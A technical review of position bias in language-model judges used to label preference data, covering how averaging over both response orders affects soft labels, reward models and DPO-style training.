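*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* provides the closest test of random against balanced orders, using judges that pick a score from a list. Six open models scored stories and summaries that people had also rated. Each model scored every text ten times, with the score options in balanced orders, random orders or one fixed order, and the researchers averaged the ten scores.

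Balanced orders were not detectably better than random ones in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, where the 95% interval for the difference in correlation with human ratings included zero. Balanced orders beat the fixed order in 8 of the 12, mainly for the judges with the strongest position bias, and never did detectably worse. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation on summaries rose by 0.083. Among the judges that benefited, about two thirds of the gain from ten readings came with the first three.

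The experiment changed the order of the score options rather than the order of the responses, and it compared ten randomly ordered readings with ten balanced ones. Ten random orders come close to balance, so the result is weak evidence about relying on a single reading. But it suggests that a developer who plans several readings of each pair doesn't need to balance the orders exactly.

Random order has a different use in training a judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes Rubric-ARM, which writes a list of criteria for each prompt and then applies them to two responses. The researchers rewarded the judge for picking the known winner and shuffled the order of the responses. Always choosing the first response would be right only half the time, so the judge couldn't earn a higher reward by favouring a position.

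Across six test sets, changing the order of the responses made Rubric-ARM's accuracy vary by 1.27 points on average, compared with 22.08 for RRM-7B. On the instruction-following benchmark where reversing every pair moved RRM-7B's score by 46.2 points, a random order gave 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Randomising removed the benefit of a favourable order but didn't make the model better at judging the responses.

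The researchers credit shuffling for much of Rubric-ARM's stability, but they report no version trained without it. An earlier judge of similar design, trained only to imitate examples, varied by just 2.47 points. When the researchers used Rubric-ARM to train other models, they had it judge each pair in both orders. For direct preference optimization, they kept only pairs that got the same verdict both times, and for reinforcement learning they averaged the two verdicts.

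### How order-sensitive judges are now

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, which tests judges without human labels. In a first check on 1,120 pairs, the verdict changed when the responses were swapped on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These rates include changes between a win and a tie, and some changes come from random sampling rather than order.

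The full test covers 13 judges and 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the share of pairs on which five of the judges changed their verdict:

| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
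| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

The hard version is closer to preference labelling, where both responses often come from the model in training. A judge that looks stable on a leaderboard may therefore be much less stable when it produces training labels. Still, most of these rates are below one half, so the rule of thumb favours single readings at the start of training if new pairs are free. If a new pair costs as much as two judge calls, only Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches the threshold.

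All 13 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Larger judges are not always more consistent, since Qwen3-4B changed its verdict less often than GPT-5-Chat. GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent as Feng and colleagues raised its reasoning setting. Inconsistency fell by 16.1% when a judge wrote one set of criteria per question and applied it to every pair of answers.

The best evidence that better models solve the problem comes from a related task, answering multiple-choice questions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, placing the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. Position effects were larger in models below 32 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, without examples, moving the correct answer changed accuracy by up to 15.3 points for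 Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 performed almost equally well wherever the correct answer was placed.

Large models were still sensitive to position in some cases. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points with position on questions in Chinese, even when it reasoned briefly before answering. When models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, long reasoning again made performance more even across positions. But these questions have correct answers, which a model can work out and then look for in any position. Li and colleagues didn't test pairwise judging, where two good responses to an open request may differ so little that reasoning doesn't settle which is better.

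*BayesJudge* did test it, on 1,000 pairs of summaries. Its position-bias coefficient enters the model twice, raising the score of the response in one position and lowering the score of the other, so the order effect b is twice the coefficient. The estimates given earlier for these judges used the coefficient itself as b, and therefore understate both the order effect and the loss from averaging. The corrected values are:

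| Judge | Verdict changed after a swap | Order effect (b) | Share of preference kept on the closest pairs | Order part of label variance, equal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.2% | −0.22 | 99% | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.9% | −1.14 | 73% | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.8% | −4.70 | 4% | 0.241 |

The last column is D²/4, the value of d² when two responses are equally good, and it can't exceed 0.25. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a second reading would waste money. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one reading in random order gives a nearly random label, and averaging isn't much better. If the order-effect model holds, a quality gap of 1 gets an averaged label of 0.51 instead of 0.73.

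### Training a judge to give the same answer twice

Developers can also train order sensitivity out of a judge. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used reinforcement learning to train judges that reason before giving a verdict. They built 22,000 pairs with a known winner, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem. Each training batch contained both orders of a pair, and in one version the judge earned a reward only if it picked the right response in both orders.

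The researchers compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on about 12,700 pairs with objectively better responses:

| Training | Accuracy, mean of the two orders | Right in both orders | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, rewarded separately | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, rewarded only if both are right | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

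Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference compared with showing it one random order, which supports using random orders in training. On JudgeBench, a smaller test of 350 pairs, however, showing both orders reduced changed verdicts from 32.9% to 27.7%.

The joint reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. Calculating from the accuracy in each order, the judge was wrong in both orders on 21.5% of pairs when each order had its own reward, and on 27.3% with the joint reward. Some conflicts had become consistently correct verdicts, and others had become consistent mistakes. If a developer had the judge read each pair once in random order, the labels would be about equally accurate with either version. If the developer instead averaged the two orders or filtered out conflicts, the joint reward would leave fewer conflicts, but more of the remaining labels would be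 confidently wrong.

A larger judge helped more. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained without the joint reward, was right 72.6% of the time on average and changed its verdict on 21.9% of pairs when the order was swapped. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to score each response separately, so order could not affect its scores. It scored the right response higher on 53.8% of pairs and tied the two on 9.4%. With ties broken at random, its accuracy is 58.5%, about the same as pairwise judges of the same size.

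### Why cheap judges still need a check

Developers often don't use the judges with the smallest order effects for labelling at scale. A project that needs hundreds of thousands of labels has good reason to choose a small or inexpensive model, and several of the large effects above come from such models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Having the judge reason at length can also cost as much as querying it a second time. The inputs in SAGE's hard version average 1,911 tokens, and the J1 judges write about 500 tokens before a verdict. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, one reading with reasoning costs the equivalent of about 3,911 input tokens, while two readings without reasoning cost about 3,822. The reasoning may well improve the verdicts, but it also leaves the judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1.

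If the judge reads each pair in only one order, the developer also can't see which pairs get conflicting judgments, and can't compute a log-odds mean if the order effect is large. Recording the order of every query and having the judge read a small random share of pairs in both orders still avoids most of the extra queries. The developer can estimate the order effect from those pairs, and can later use the recorded orders to add an order term to the loss without querying the judge again.

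## Does the order effect shift every pair alike?

An order effect estimated on a sample of pairs can correct the rest only if the effect is about the same for every pair. Researchers often assume that it is. *OffsetBias* (2024), for example, leaves position bias out of its benchmark of judge biases because that bias is "not tied to any specific instruction-response pair". OSCAR's 0.99 correlation is only weak evidence of a constant shift for each judge, because it would have been high for almost any order effect.

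Both kinds of averaging still favour the better response when the order effect differs from pair to pair, but neither is guaranteed to if the two responses in a pair gain different amounts from coming first.

### An error that survives the swap

Suppose i and j are equally good, but i gains 2.0 in log-odds from coming first and j gains only 0.5. The judge then prefers i with probability 0.88 when i comes first and 0.38 when j comes first. Averaging the two probabilities gives a label of 0.63. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.68. Both methods favour i, although the correct label is 0.5.

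If b_i and b_j are the two gains, the readings are

logit(p1) = Δ + b_i
logit(p2) = Δ − b_j

and their mean is Δ + (b_i − b_j)/2. Half the difference between the gains therefore survives in the log-odds mean. The simple average shrinks this error along with everything else, so its reward gap is wrong by 0.53 instead of 0.75. The two readings give no sign of the problem, because a judge with a real quality gap of 0.75 and an order effect of 1.25 would produce exactly the same numbers.

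Extra gain that varies at random only adds noise, but it does more harm when it depends on a feature of the response. Suppose long responses gain 2.0 from coming first and short ones gain 0.5. Every comparison between a long and a short response of equal quality then gets a label of 0.63 in favour of the long one. The reward model learns to score long responses higher, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. Equally good responses of similar length would still get the correct label of 0.5, so a check on those pairs would not reveal the problem.

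The order effect could plausibly depend on which responses are being compared. Most language models process text from left to right, so the judge reads the second response in light of the first but not the reverse. A long, carefully formatted response might set a standard when it comes first but look wordy when it comes second. A factual error might be easier to spot after a correct answer than before one. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern that rotating a list of options doesn't correct for which options are next to each other, even though the options influence one another inside the prompt.

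### Why conflicts gather on close pairs

The best-known evidence suggests that the order effect varies with the quality gap between the two answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected more than 100,000 judgments from 12 commercial judges on two benchmarks, one of general questions and one of software design. Every judge was more consistent when one answer was clearly better. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) cites this work as showing that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small. Its own test, on pairs of scientific papers, found that judges were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, though the relationship was weak.

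This might seem to rule out a constant shift, but a constant shift predicts it. The order effect is 1.5 in every row of this table:

| Quality gap (Δ) | Reading with i first | Reading with i second | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds | Chance of conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 3.0 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 3.0 | 38% |
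| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 19% |

The last column assumes that the developer draws a verdict at random from each reading. The same shift in log-odds reverses a weak preference more easily than a strong one, so conflicts are more common on close pairs even when the order effect shifts every pair equally.

Part of the pattern also comes from how Shi and colleagues measure quality. They calculate the quality gap from the same judgments, as the distance between a model's win rate and one half, and they count conflicts as ties. If all of a model's comparisons conflicted, its quality gap would therefore be zero, however good or bad its answers were.

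Differences between datasets are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset. The order effect could be stronger in that dataset, or the pairs could be closer in quality.

The direction of the conflicts is more informative than their number. With randomly drawn verdicts, the chance of picking the first position twice, divided by the chance of picking the second position twice, is

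p1(1 − p2) / ((1 − p1)p2) = e^(2b)

Some pairs produce a conflict, where the judge picks the same position in both orders. The quality gap cancels out of the ratio of first-position conflicts to second-position conflicts. If the order effect b is constant, this ratio should be the same for close and lopsided pairs, for short and long responses, and for every task. A developer can check this without any probabilities, by counting conflicts in each group. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini picked the first position twice on 27 pairs and the second twice on 273. Half the logarithm of that ratio gives an order effect of −1.16. The fitted coefficient is about −0.57, and the order effect is twice that, or about −1.14. Both estimates come from the same data, so their close agreement doesn't test whether b is constant across groups.

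### Variation by task, language and length

The order effect varies by task. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first position on some tasks and the second on others. Pairs closer in quality would make a judge's position bias more visible but can't reverse its direction, so a single constant shift can't describe the order effect in these judges.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, also suggests that the order effect varies, in this case with the criterion and the language. Judges asked about relevance picked the first position in both orders on 17.9% of comparisons and the second position in both orders on 2.9%. For naturalness, the figures were 13.2% and 8.6%. The formula above turns these into order effects of about 0.91 for relevance and 0.21 for naturalness. It gives 1.08 for English and 0.83 for Urdu. These values are rough because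 the percentages are averages over several judges and the formula ignores ties.

A judge's average order effect can also hide opposite effects on individual questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won most of GPT-4.1-mini's votes on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance. Yet 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant position effect when tested separately. In such a test, a difference in quality can look like a position effect unless each response comes first equally often.

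Averaging over both orders still works when the order effect varies by prompt, language or criterion, because these are the same for both responses in a pair.

Length and style, by contrast, can vary within a pair. Shi and colleagues used a regression to look for an effect of length, with a score that rises when a useful variable is removed. For their measure of positional lean, removing the average length of the answers raised the score by 15, compared with 230 for the quality gap, 286 for the task and 1,462 for the judge. They conclude that position bias depends only very weakly on length.

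That result doesn't rule out the error that survives averaging. The regression tests whether longer answers go with a stronger lean toward one position. When the two responses gain different amounts, the ratio of first-position to second-position conflicts becomes e^(b_i + b_j). This ratio depends on the sum of the gains, but the surviving error depends on their difference, so the direction of the conflicts can't reveal it. Shi and colleagues leave interactions between such factors to future work.

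Judges favour longer responses, and this may be partly because longer responses gain more from being shown first. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a comparison a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A plain preference for length would also produce these figures. *PRIMEAPE* reports position bias and length bias separately, which doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

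### Splitting verdicts into preference and position

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured position bias in judges that select training data. In one of their formats, the judge compares a candidate response with a fixed reference response to the same prompt and gives one of five verdicts, scored from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the response shown first.

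Each judge ran the comparison in both orders for 500 candidates. Moving the candidate to slot B reverses the sign of a preference for the candidate but not of a preference for a slot. Half the difference between the two verdicts therefore gives the preference for the candidate, and half their sum gives the slot bias. This is the same calculation as for Δ and b, but on a five-point scale instead of in log-odds.

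| Judge | Mean preference for the candidate | Slot bias | Correlation of preference with GPT-4 ratings | "Tie" when comparing a response with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 0.10 | 42.3% |

The negative preferences are expected because the reference was usually a better-than-average response. DeepSeek and Qwen lean toward slot B, while Nemotron leans strongly toward slot A. Nemotron's preferences hardly follow the GPT-4 ratings, so averaging over both orders removes its slot bias but leaves little useful information.

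Gondara and colleagues also ran a tournament in which each pair appeared only once, with the earlier-listed response always in slot A. On prompts with four candidates, Nemotron selected the first-listed response 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek selected the last-listed response 44.6% of the time. List order was almost unrelated to quality, so both figures would be about 25% without a position effect.

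If the order effect shifts every pair alike, it should also appear when a judge compares a response with itself. Nemotron's average verdict on these comparisons was +0.92, almost the same as its slot bias on ordinary pairs. DeepSeek and Qwen nearly always answered "tie", so their average verdicts must have been within 0.1 of zero, whereas a constant shift would give −0.33. Either these judges recognise identical texts, or their shift is too small to move their verdicts out of the range they call a tie.

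The published confidence intervals suggest that the bias also varies from pair to pair. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the interval around the mean of −0.33 is ±0.09. With 500 pairs, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.0 for the bias on single pairs. If a judge had never leaned toward slot A, every value would lie between −2 and 0, and a mean of −0.33 would limit the standard deviation to at most 0.74. Both judges must therefore have leaned toward slot A on some pairs. A constant shift couldn't produce this pattern unless the judge's answers varied at random, which Gondara and colleagues limited by always taking the most probable token.

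The split treats the five verdicts as evenly spaced and can be distorted near the ends of the scale. Suppose verdicts run from −2 to 2, with positive values favoring slot A, and a judge prefers the candidate by 2 and has a slot bias of +1. With the candidate in slot A, the verdict should be 3, but the scale stops at 2. With the candidate in slot B, the verdict is −1. The split then gives a preference of 1.5 instead of 2 and a bias of 0.5 instead of 1. A constant bias can therefore look weaker on pairs where the judge has a strong preference, because the scale cuts off the verdict.

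### Extreme probabilities

Log-odds have no such limit, so a single overconfident reading can dominate their mean. Readings of 0.999 and 0.30 average 0.65, but their log-odds are 6.91 and −0.85, which average 3.03, or 0.95 as a probability, so the second reading, in which the judge preferred j, has little effect.

The log-odds mean also depends on differences between readings that may mean nothing. A first reading of 0.99 would give a reward gap of 1.87, and 0.9999 would give 4.18, while the simple average would stay at about 0.65. If the order-effect model holds exactly, the log-odds mean is right and the simple average badly understates the preference. But this assumes that a reading of 0.999 reflects a stronger preference than 0.99, and not just a more predictable next word. A developer can cap the readings at 0.99, but the choice of cap then largely determines the label.

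Probabilities very close to 0 or 1 are common when the judge writes a rationale before its verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the standard deviation of judges' probability distributions over the possible verdicts. When GPT-4o ranked pairs from RewardBench, the standard deviation averaged 0.065 without a rationale and 0.002 with one. For a single choice between two options, these values correspond to probabilities of 0.996 and 0.999996 for the favored option, or log-odds of 5.5 and 12.4.

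*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found the same pattern in a fact-checking judge that reasons before it answers. In all 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a probability of at least 0.99998. Xu explains that the model has already settled on a verdict in its reasoning, so the verdict token only restates it.

Averaging the log-odds of such readings can turn tiny differences in how close they are to 0 or 1 into a confident label. Suppose a judge gives i a probability of 0.99998 when i comes first and 0.000002 when it comes second. The simple average is 0.50. The log-odds are 10.8 and −13.1, and their mean converts back to a probability of 0.24, a clear preference for j that depends on the fifth and sixth decimal places of the judge's probabilities.

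A rationale also changes what the two readings measure. The judge writes a different argument in each order, and each reading measures how strongly that argument favours i or j. If 7 in 10 of the arguments the judge might write with i first favour i, p1 should be 0.7, but the reading after any one of them will be near 0 or 1. The two readings therefore can't be treated as a single preference shifted up and down by b.

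To estimate the underlying probabilities, a developer could sample many rationales in each order and count the verdicts. This takes a lot of compute, and sampling 16 rationales per order made Lee and colleagues' labels worse. Leaving out the rationale has mixed effects on accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, doing so raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.6% to 90.5% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 74.2% to 68.6%. They also found that rationales made severe position bias more frequent.

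A judge's probabilities are useful even on conflicting pairs if they keep some spread. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities kept some spread even when it gave a rationale. When Wang and colleagues combined its two verdicts on RewardBench, using a scale that allowed ties, its accuracy was 56.7%. Its accuracy was 73.1% when they instead averaged the two probability distributions and then picked the most probable verdict. The simple average can use this information without letting one extreme probability decide the label.

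### Measurements that would settle the question

To measure how much the order effect varies across pairs, researchers would need a judge to read each pair many times in both orders. Repeating only one order is not enough, because a judge's verdicts can be repeatable and still position-biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of all the judges, with a test-retest score of 0.992, and was also among the most position-biased. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer because it tests all 1,850 of its preference pairs in both orders, but it repeats requests on only 48 examples.

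If the judge gives only verdicts, precise estimates for single pairs are expensive. For readings of 0.88 and 0.38, 20 verdicts in each order would estimate the pair's order effect with a standard error of about 0.4 in log-odds, and 100 in each order would reduce this to about 0.2. It would be more efficient to fit all pairs together, with an order effect that can vary by task, pair and response length:

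logit P(first response wins) = quality gap + b_task + b_pair + c × (length of first) + d × (length of second)

The quality gap here is the first response's quality minus the second's. If the task and pair terms are near zero and length has no effect, the order effect shifts every pair by the same amount. If b varies only by task or pair, averaging the log-odds over both orders still cancels it. If c and d differ, the average keeps an error of (c − d)/2 per unit of length difference.

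Readings in both orders can reveal the sum of c and d, but not their difference, because the error left after averaging can't be distinguished from a quality gap. Researchers would need an outside measure of quality, such as pairs that people rated equally good but that differ in length. If the log-odds mean still favours the longer response on those pairs, the judge has a length bias that swapping doesn't remove. Having the same judge score each response alone could help show whether position contributes to that bias. A developer who only wants correct labels doesn't need to know whether it does, since a plain preference for length would distort the reward model in the same way.

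## Does the size of the label change what is trained?

In the running example, the simple average gives a label of 0.651 and the log-odds mean gives 0.731. This difference has no effect if training uses only the winner of each pair, and developers can correct for it if every reward shrinks by the same factor.

### Both averages name the same winner

The simple average favours i when q is above one half, which means p1 + p2 > 1. The log-odds mean favours i when logit(p1) + logit(p2) > 0. To see that these conditions are equivalent, rewrite the first as

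p1 > 1 − p2

The logit rises whenever the probability rises, so taking it on both sides preserves the inequality:

logit(p1) > logit(1 − p2)

Replacing a probability with its complement inverts the odds, so logit(1 − p2) = −logit(p2). The inequality logit(p1) > logit(1 − p2) therefore becomes logit(p1) + logit(p2) > 0. Every step also works in reverse.

Cai and colleagues prove the same result within the order-effect model, but this argument doesn't need that model. It holds for any two readings strictly between 0 and 1, even if the order effect differs from pair to pair. If coming first helps one response more than the other, both averages may give the wrong winner, but they will still give the same one.

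A developer who binarises the labels therefore gets the same training data from either average. This covers ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only a winner and a loser. The choice of average matters if the developer uses a cut-off other than one half. Discarding labels between 0.3 and 0.7 would drop the running example under the simple average but keep it under the log-odds mean. Keeping the most confident half of the pairs is safer. Cai and colleagues show that the averaged label always rises with the quality gap, so both averages rank the pairs identically if the order effect is constant.

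With more than two readings, the simple average and the log-odds mean can give different winners. Suppose a developer uses two prompts in each order and gets readings of 0.999, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The simple average is 0.47, so j wins, but the log-odds mean is 0.75, so i wins.

### Uniform shrinkage and the KL penalty

If the labels stay soft, their size sets the reward gaps. The effect of those gaps on the language model depends on a second quantity, the KL penalty. During reinforcement learning, developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

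E[r] − β × KL

KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. If averaging multiplies every reward by the same factor c, the objective becomes

E[cr] − β × KL = c × (E[r] − (β/c) × KL)

The c in front doesn't change which model is best, so training on the shrunken rewards has the same optimum as training on the original rewards with a penalty 1/c times as strong.

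For close pairs, Cai and colleagues show that averaging acts roughly like such a constant factor, 1 − D². With an order effect of 1.5, the factor is 0.60, which makes the penalty effectively 1.7 times as strong. For the judges in *BayesJudge*, the penalty multiplier is about 1.4 for GPT-4o-mini and 28 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The effect on the model can be large. The best model under this objective multiplies the starting model's odds of producing i rather than j by e^(Δr/β). With β = 0.5, the true gap of 1 in the running example multiplies the odds by 7.4, but the shrunken gap of 0.62 multiplies them by 3.5.

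A developer can undo uniform shrinkage by multiplying the rewards by 1/c or by lowering β to cβ. Developers often do this without knowing that the labels have shrunk, when they scale rewards to a standard spread or try several values of β. Procedures that only rank responses need no correction. In best-of-N selection, for example, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change which response it picks.

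Without a correction, small rewards can also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when a reward model gives a language model's responses nearly equal scores, the training objective is almost flat, however accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a language model more slowly than a less accurate reward model whose scores vary more. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. Multiplying rewards by 0.6 cuts their variance to 36% of the original.

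### Shrinkage that differs between pairs

A single multiplier can't correct rewards that have shrunk by different amounts. Suppose a judge's order effect is 0.3 when it compares responses with and without citations, and 2 when it compares clear layouts with poor ones. Its preference is 1 for citations and 1.5 for a clear layout, in log-odds.

| Feature | Judge's value | Order effect | Averaged label | Learned reward gap |
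|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1 | 0.3 | 0.727 | 0.98 |
| Clear layout | 1.5 | 2 | 0.674 | 0.73 |

Every label favors the right response. But the reward model then scores a response that has only citations 0.25 higher than one that has only a clear layout, while the judge would prefer the layout by 0.5. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't correct the order. The log-odds mean would give gaps of 1 for citations and 1.5 for layout, which puts the two responses in the right order.

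Under the order-effect model, averaging never reverses the winner of a labelled pair, but it can reverse the winner of a pair that the reward model scores later. How often it does so depends on how much the order effect varies. The rough estimates of the order effect from *PRIMEAPE*, 0.91 for relevance and 0.21 for naturalness, imply that close pairs keep 82% of their preference for relevance and 99% for naturalness. With those figures, the reward model would rank two features wrongly only if their true values were within about 20% of each other.

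Using several judges can cause larger distortions. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels the coding prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 labels the writing prompts, averaging keeps 99% of the preference in close coding comparisons and 4% in close writing comparisons. The reward model would learn almost nothing about which of two similar pieces of writing is better, and reinforcement learning would mostly improve the code. Correcting the rewards separately for each judge would help if the developer recorded which judge labelled each pair.

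Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that works well for one language model can give another model's responses nearly equal scores. Late in training, a model's responses to a prompt may also be close in quality, and averaging removes the largest share of the gap between close pairs. If so, the gaps would shrink most, in proportion, where the rewards already vary least.

### Two ways to use a soft label in DPO

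DPO treats the language model itself as the reward model. The implicit reward of a response is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Let h be the implicit reward of i minus that of j, which takes the place of Δr. For a pair that i wins, ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(h), which keeps falling as h grows.

*C2-DPO* (2025) describes this as classification with hard labels. Conservative DPO instead uses soft labels, with the same label, 1 − ε, for every winner. A developer who has a label for each pair can use those labels in place of the constant. The loss then has the same form as for a reward model, so training stops at h = logit(q). In the running example with β = 0.1, the probability of i relative to j can grow by a factor of about 500 from its starting value with the averaged label, and by about 22,000 with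 the log-odds mean. These factors are less extreme than they look because they apply to whole responses and accumulate over many tokens. Lowering β offsets uniform shrinkage here too.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes an alternative, geometric DPO. It replaces the winner's probability π(i) with the weighted geometric mean π(i)^q π(j)^(1−q), and the loser's probability with π(i)^(1−q) π(j)^q. In the logarithm of their ratio, the exponents combine to 2q − 1:

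L = −log σ((2q − 1)h)

The factor 2q − 1 is 1 for a certain win and 0 for a label of one half, so an evenly matched pair has no effect on training. The next table shows how strongly a training step widens the gap h under each loss. Negative numbers mean the step narrows the gap.

| Loss and label | h = 0 | h = 0.62 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, i wins | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO, 0.651 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.23 |
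| Geometric DPO, 0.651 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Conservative DPO, 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| Geometric DPO, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conservative and geometric DPO start out identically. Conservative DPO uses the label as a target, so it shrinks the gap whenever it exceeds 0.62. Geometric DPO uses the label as a weight, so it keeps widening the gap, but at a reduced rate.

Reward modelling has a similar technique. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained its reward models with a Bradley–Terry loss scaled by how strongly annotators preferred the winner, because earlier work had found that this loss beat both the plain version and one that uses preference strength as a margin.

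When the label is a weight, shrinkage from averaging makes a pair count for less. The running example gets a weight of 0.30 with the simple average and 0.46 with the log-odds mean. If all the weights shrink by the same factor c, replacing β with β/c in geometric DPO restores the original loss exactly, because β and the weight appear only as a product. The developer therefore corrects for the shrinkage by raising β, whereas conservative DPO requires lowering it. If the order effect varies between pairs, those with the strongest effect lose the most influence. That may be useful if a strong order effect signals a poor judgment, but it discards information if the order effect hides a real preference of the judge.

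### Averaging before the loss or training on both readings

With conservative DPO, as with a reward model, averaging the two readings into one label gives the same expected loss as training on each reading separately. The two procedures differ with geometric DPO because its loss isn't linear in the label.

In the running example, the readings of 0.924 and 0.378 become weights of 0.848 and −0.245, where the minus sign means the second reading favours j. Averaging first gives a weight of 0.302, and the loss keeps falling as h grows. If the developer trains on both readings instead, they push h in opposite directions and balance at h = 1.82. The first training step is the same either way, and the two methods differ only as the gap widens.

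If the judge's readings in the two orders are 0.98 and 0.02, their average is one half, and geometric DPO ignores the pair. Training on both readings separately instead pulls h toward zero, as a tie would in conservative DPO. Reading each pair once, in random order, gives the same expected loss as training on both readings. So with geometric DPO, a developer who skips the second query to save money also changes the training objective.

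### Win rates with averaged labels

The 2024 paper that proposed geometric DPO tested these losses on labels averaged over both orders. The judge was an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 L, and the model being trained was PaLM 2 XS. The four datasets contained about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, 44,000 pairs of helpful dialogue, 42,000 pairs of harmless dialogue, and 60,000 pairs of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a film (Plasma Plan).

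In the original versions of the first three datasets, most averaged labels were between 0.95 and 1, which would have left little difference between the losses. The researchers therefore built closer pairs by pairing each original winner with a new response from PaLM 2 L. They also made a "skewed" version of Plasma Plan, with about 30,000 pairs, by removing pairs with labels of 0.8 or more. Ordinary DPO used the same averaged labels, converted to binary.

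The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to one from PaLM 2 L:

| Training | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | Plasma Plan | Skewed Plasma Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.2% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 68.6% |
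| Geometric DPO | 19.3% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

Geometric DPO did best on every dataset. Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, which trains on plain wins and losses, on every dataset except the summaries. The gap was widest on Plasma Plan, and it grew when the comparison responses came from GPT-4. Geometric DPO then scored 72.4%, ordinary DPO 66.2% and conservative DPO 35.7%.

The skewed dataset is closest to what a strong order effect would produce, because it contains no confident labels. On this dataset, conservative DPO scored 16 points below ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO used only the winners, so its result would have been the same with the log-odds mean. This suggests that binarising a set of modest labels can be better than using them directly as targets.

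The researchers attribute conservative DPO's weakness to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing good text. Conservative DPO was the best of the three methods at predicting the judge's preferences on Plasma Plan, averaged over several sources of responses. Ordinary DPO's accuracy dropped from 94.0% on the kind of pairs it had trained on to 61.6% when one response came from GPT-4. But the output of a language model that always chooses its most probable next token depends on where its distribution peaks. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO matched the training data closely and kept its peak in a region of low reward, because the data had a peak there. Ordinary and geometric DPO moved probability to actions with higher rewards.

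Another possible explanation is the strength of the KL penalty, β. A label of 0.75 limits conservative DPO to a gap of 1.10, while the other two losses have no limit. On Plasma Plan, geometric DPO worked best with β = 0.3 and ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. Testing conservative DPO with β well below 0.1 would show how much of its deficit disappears when the same labels can produce larger changes.

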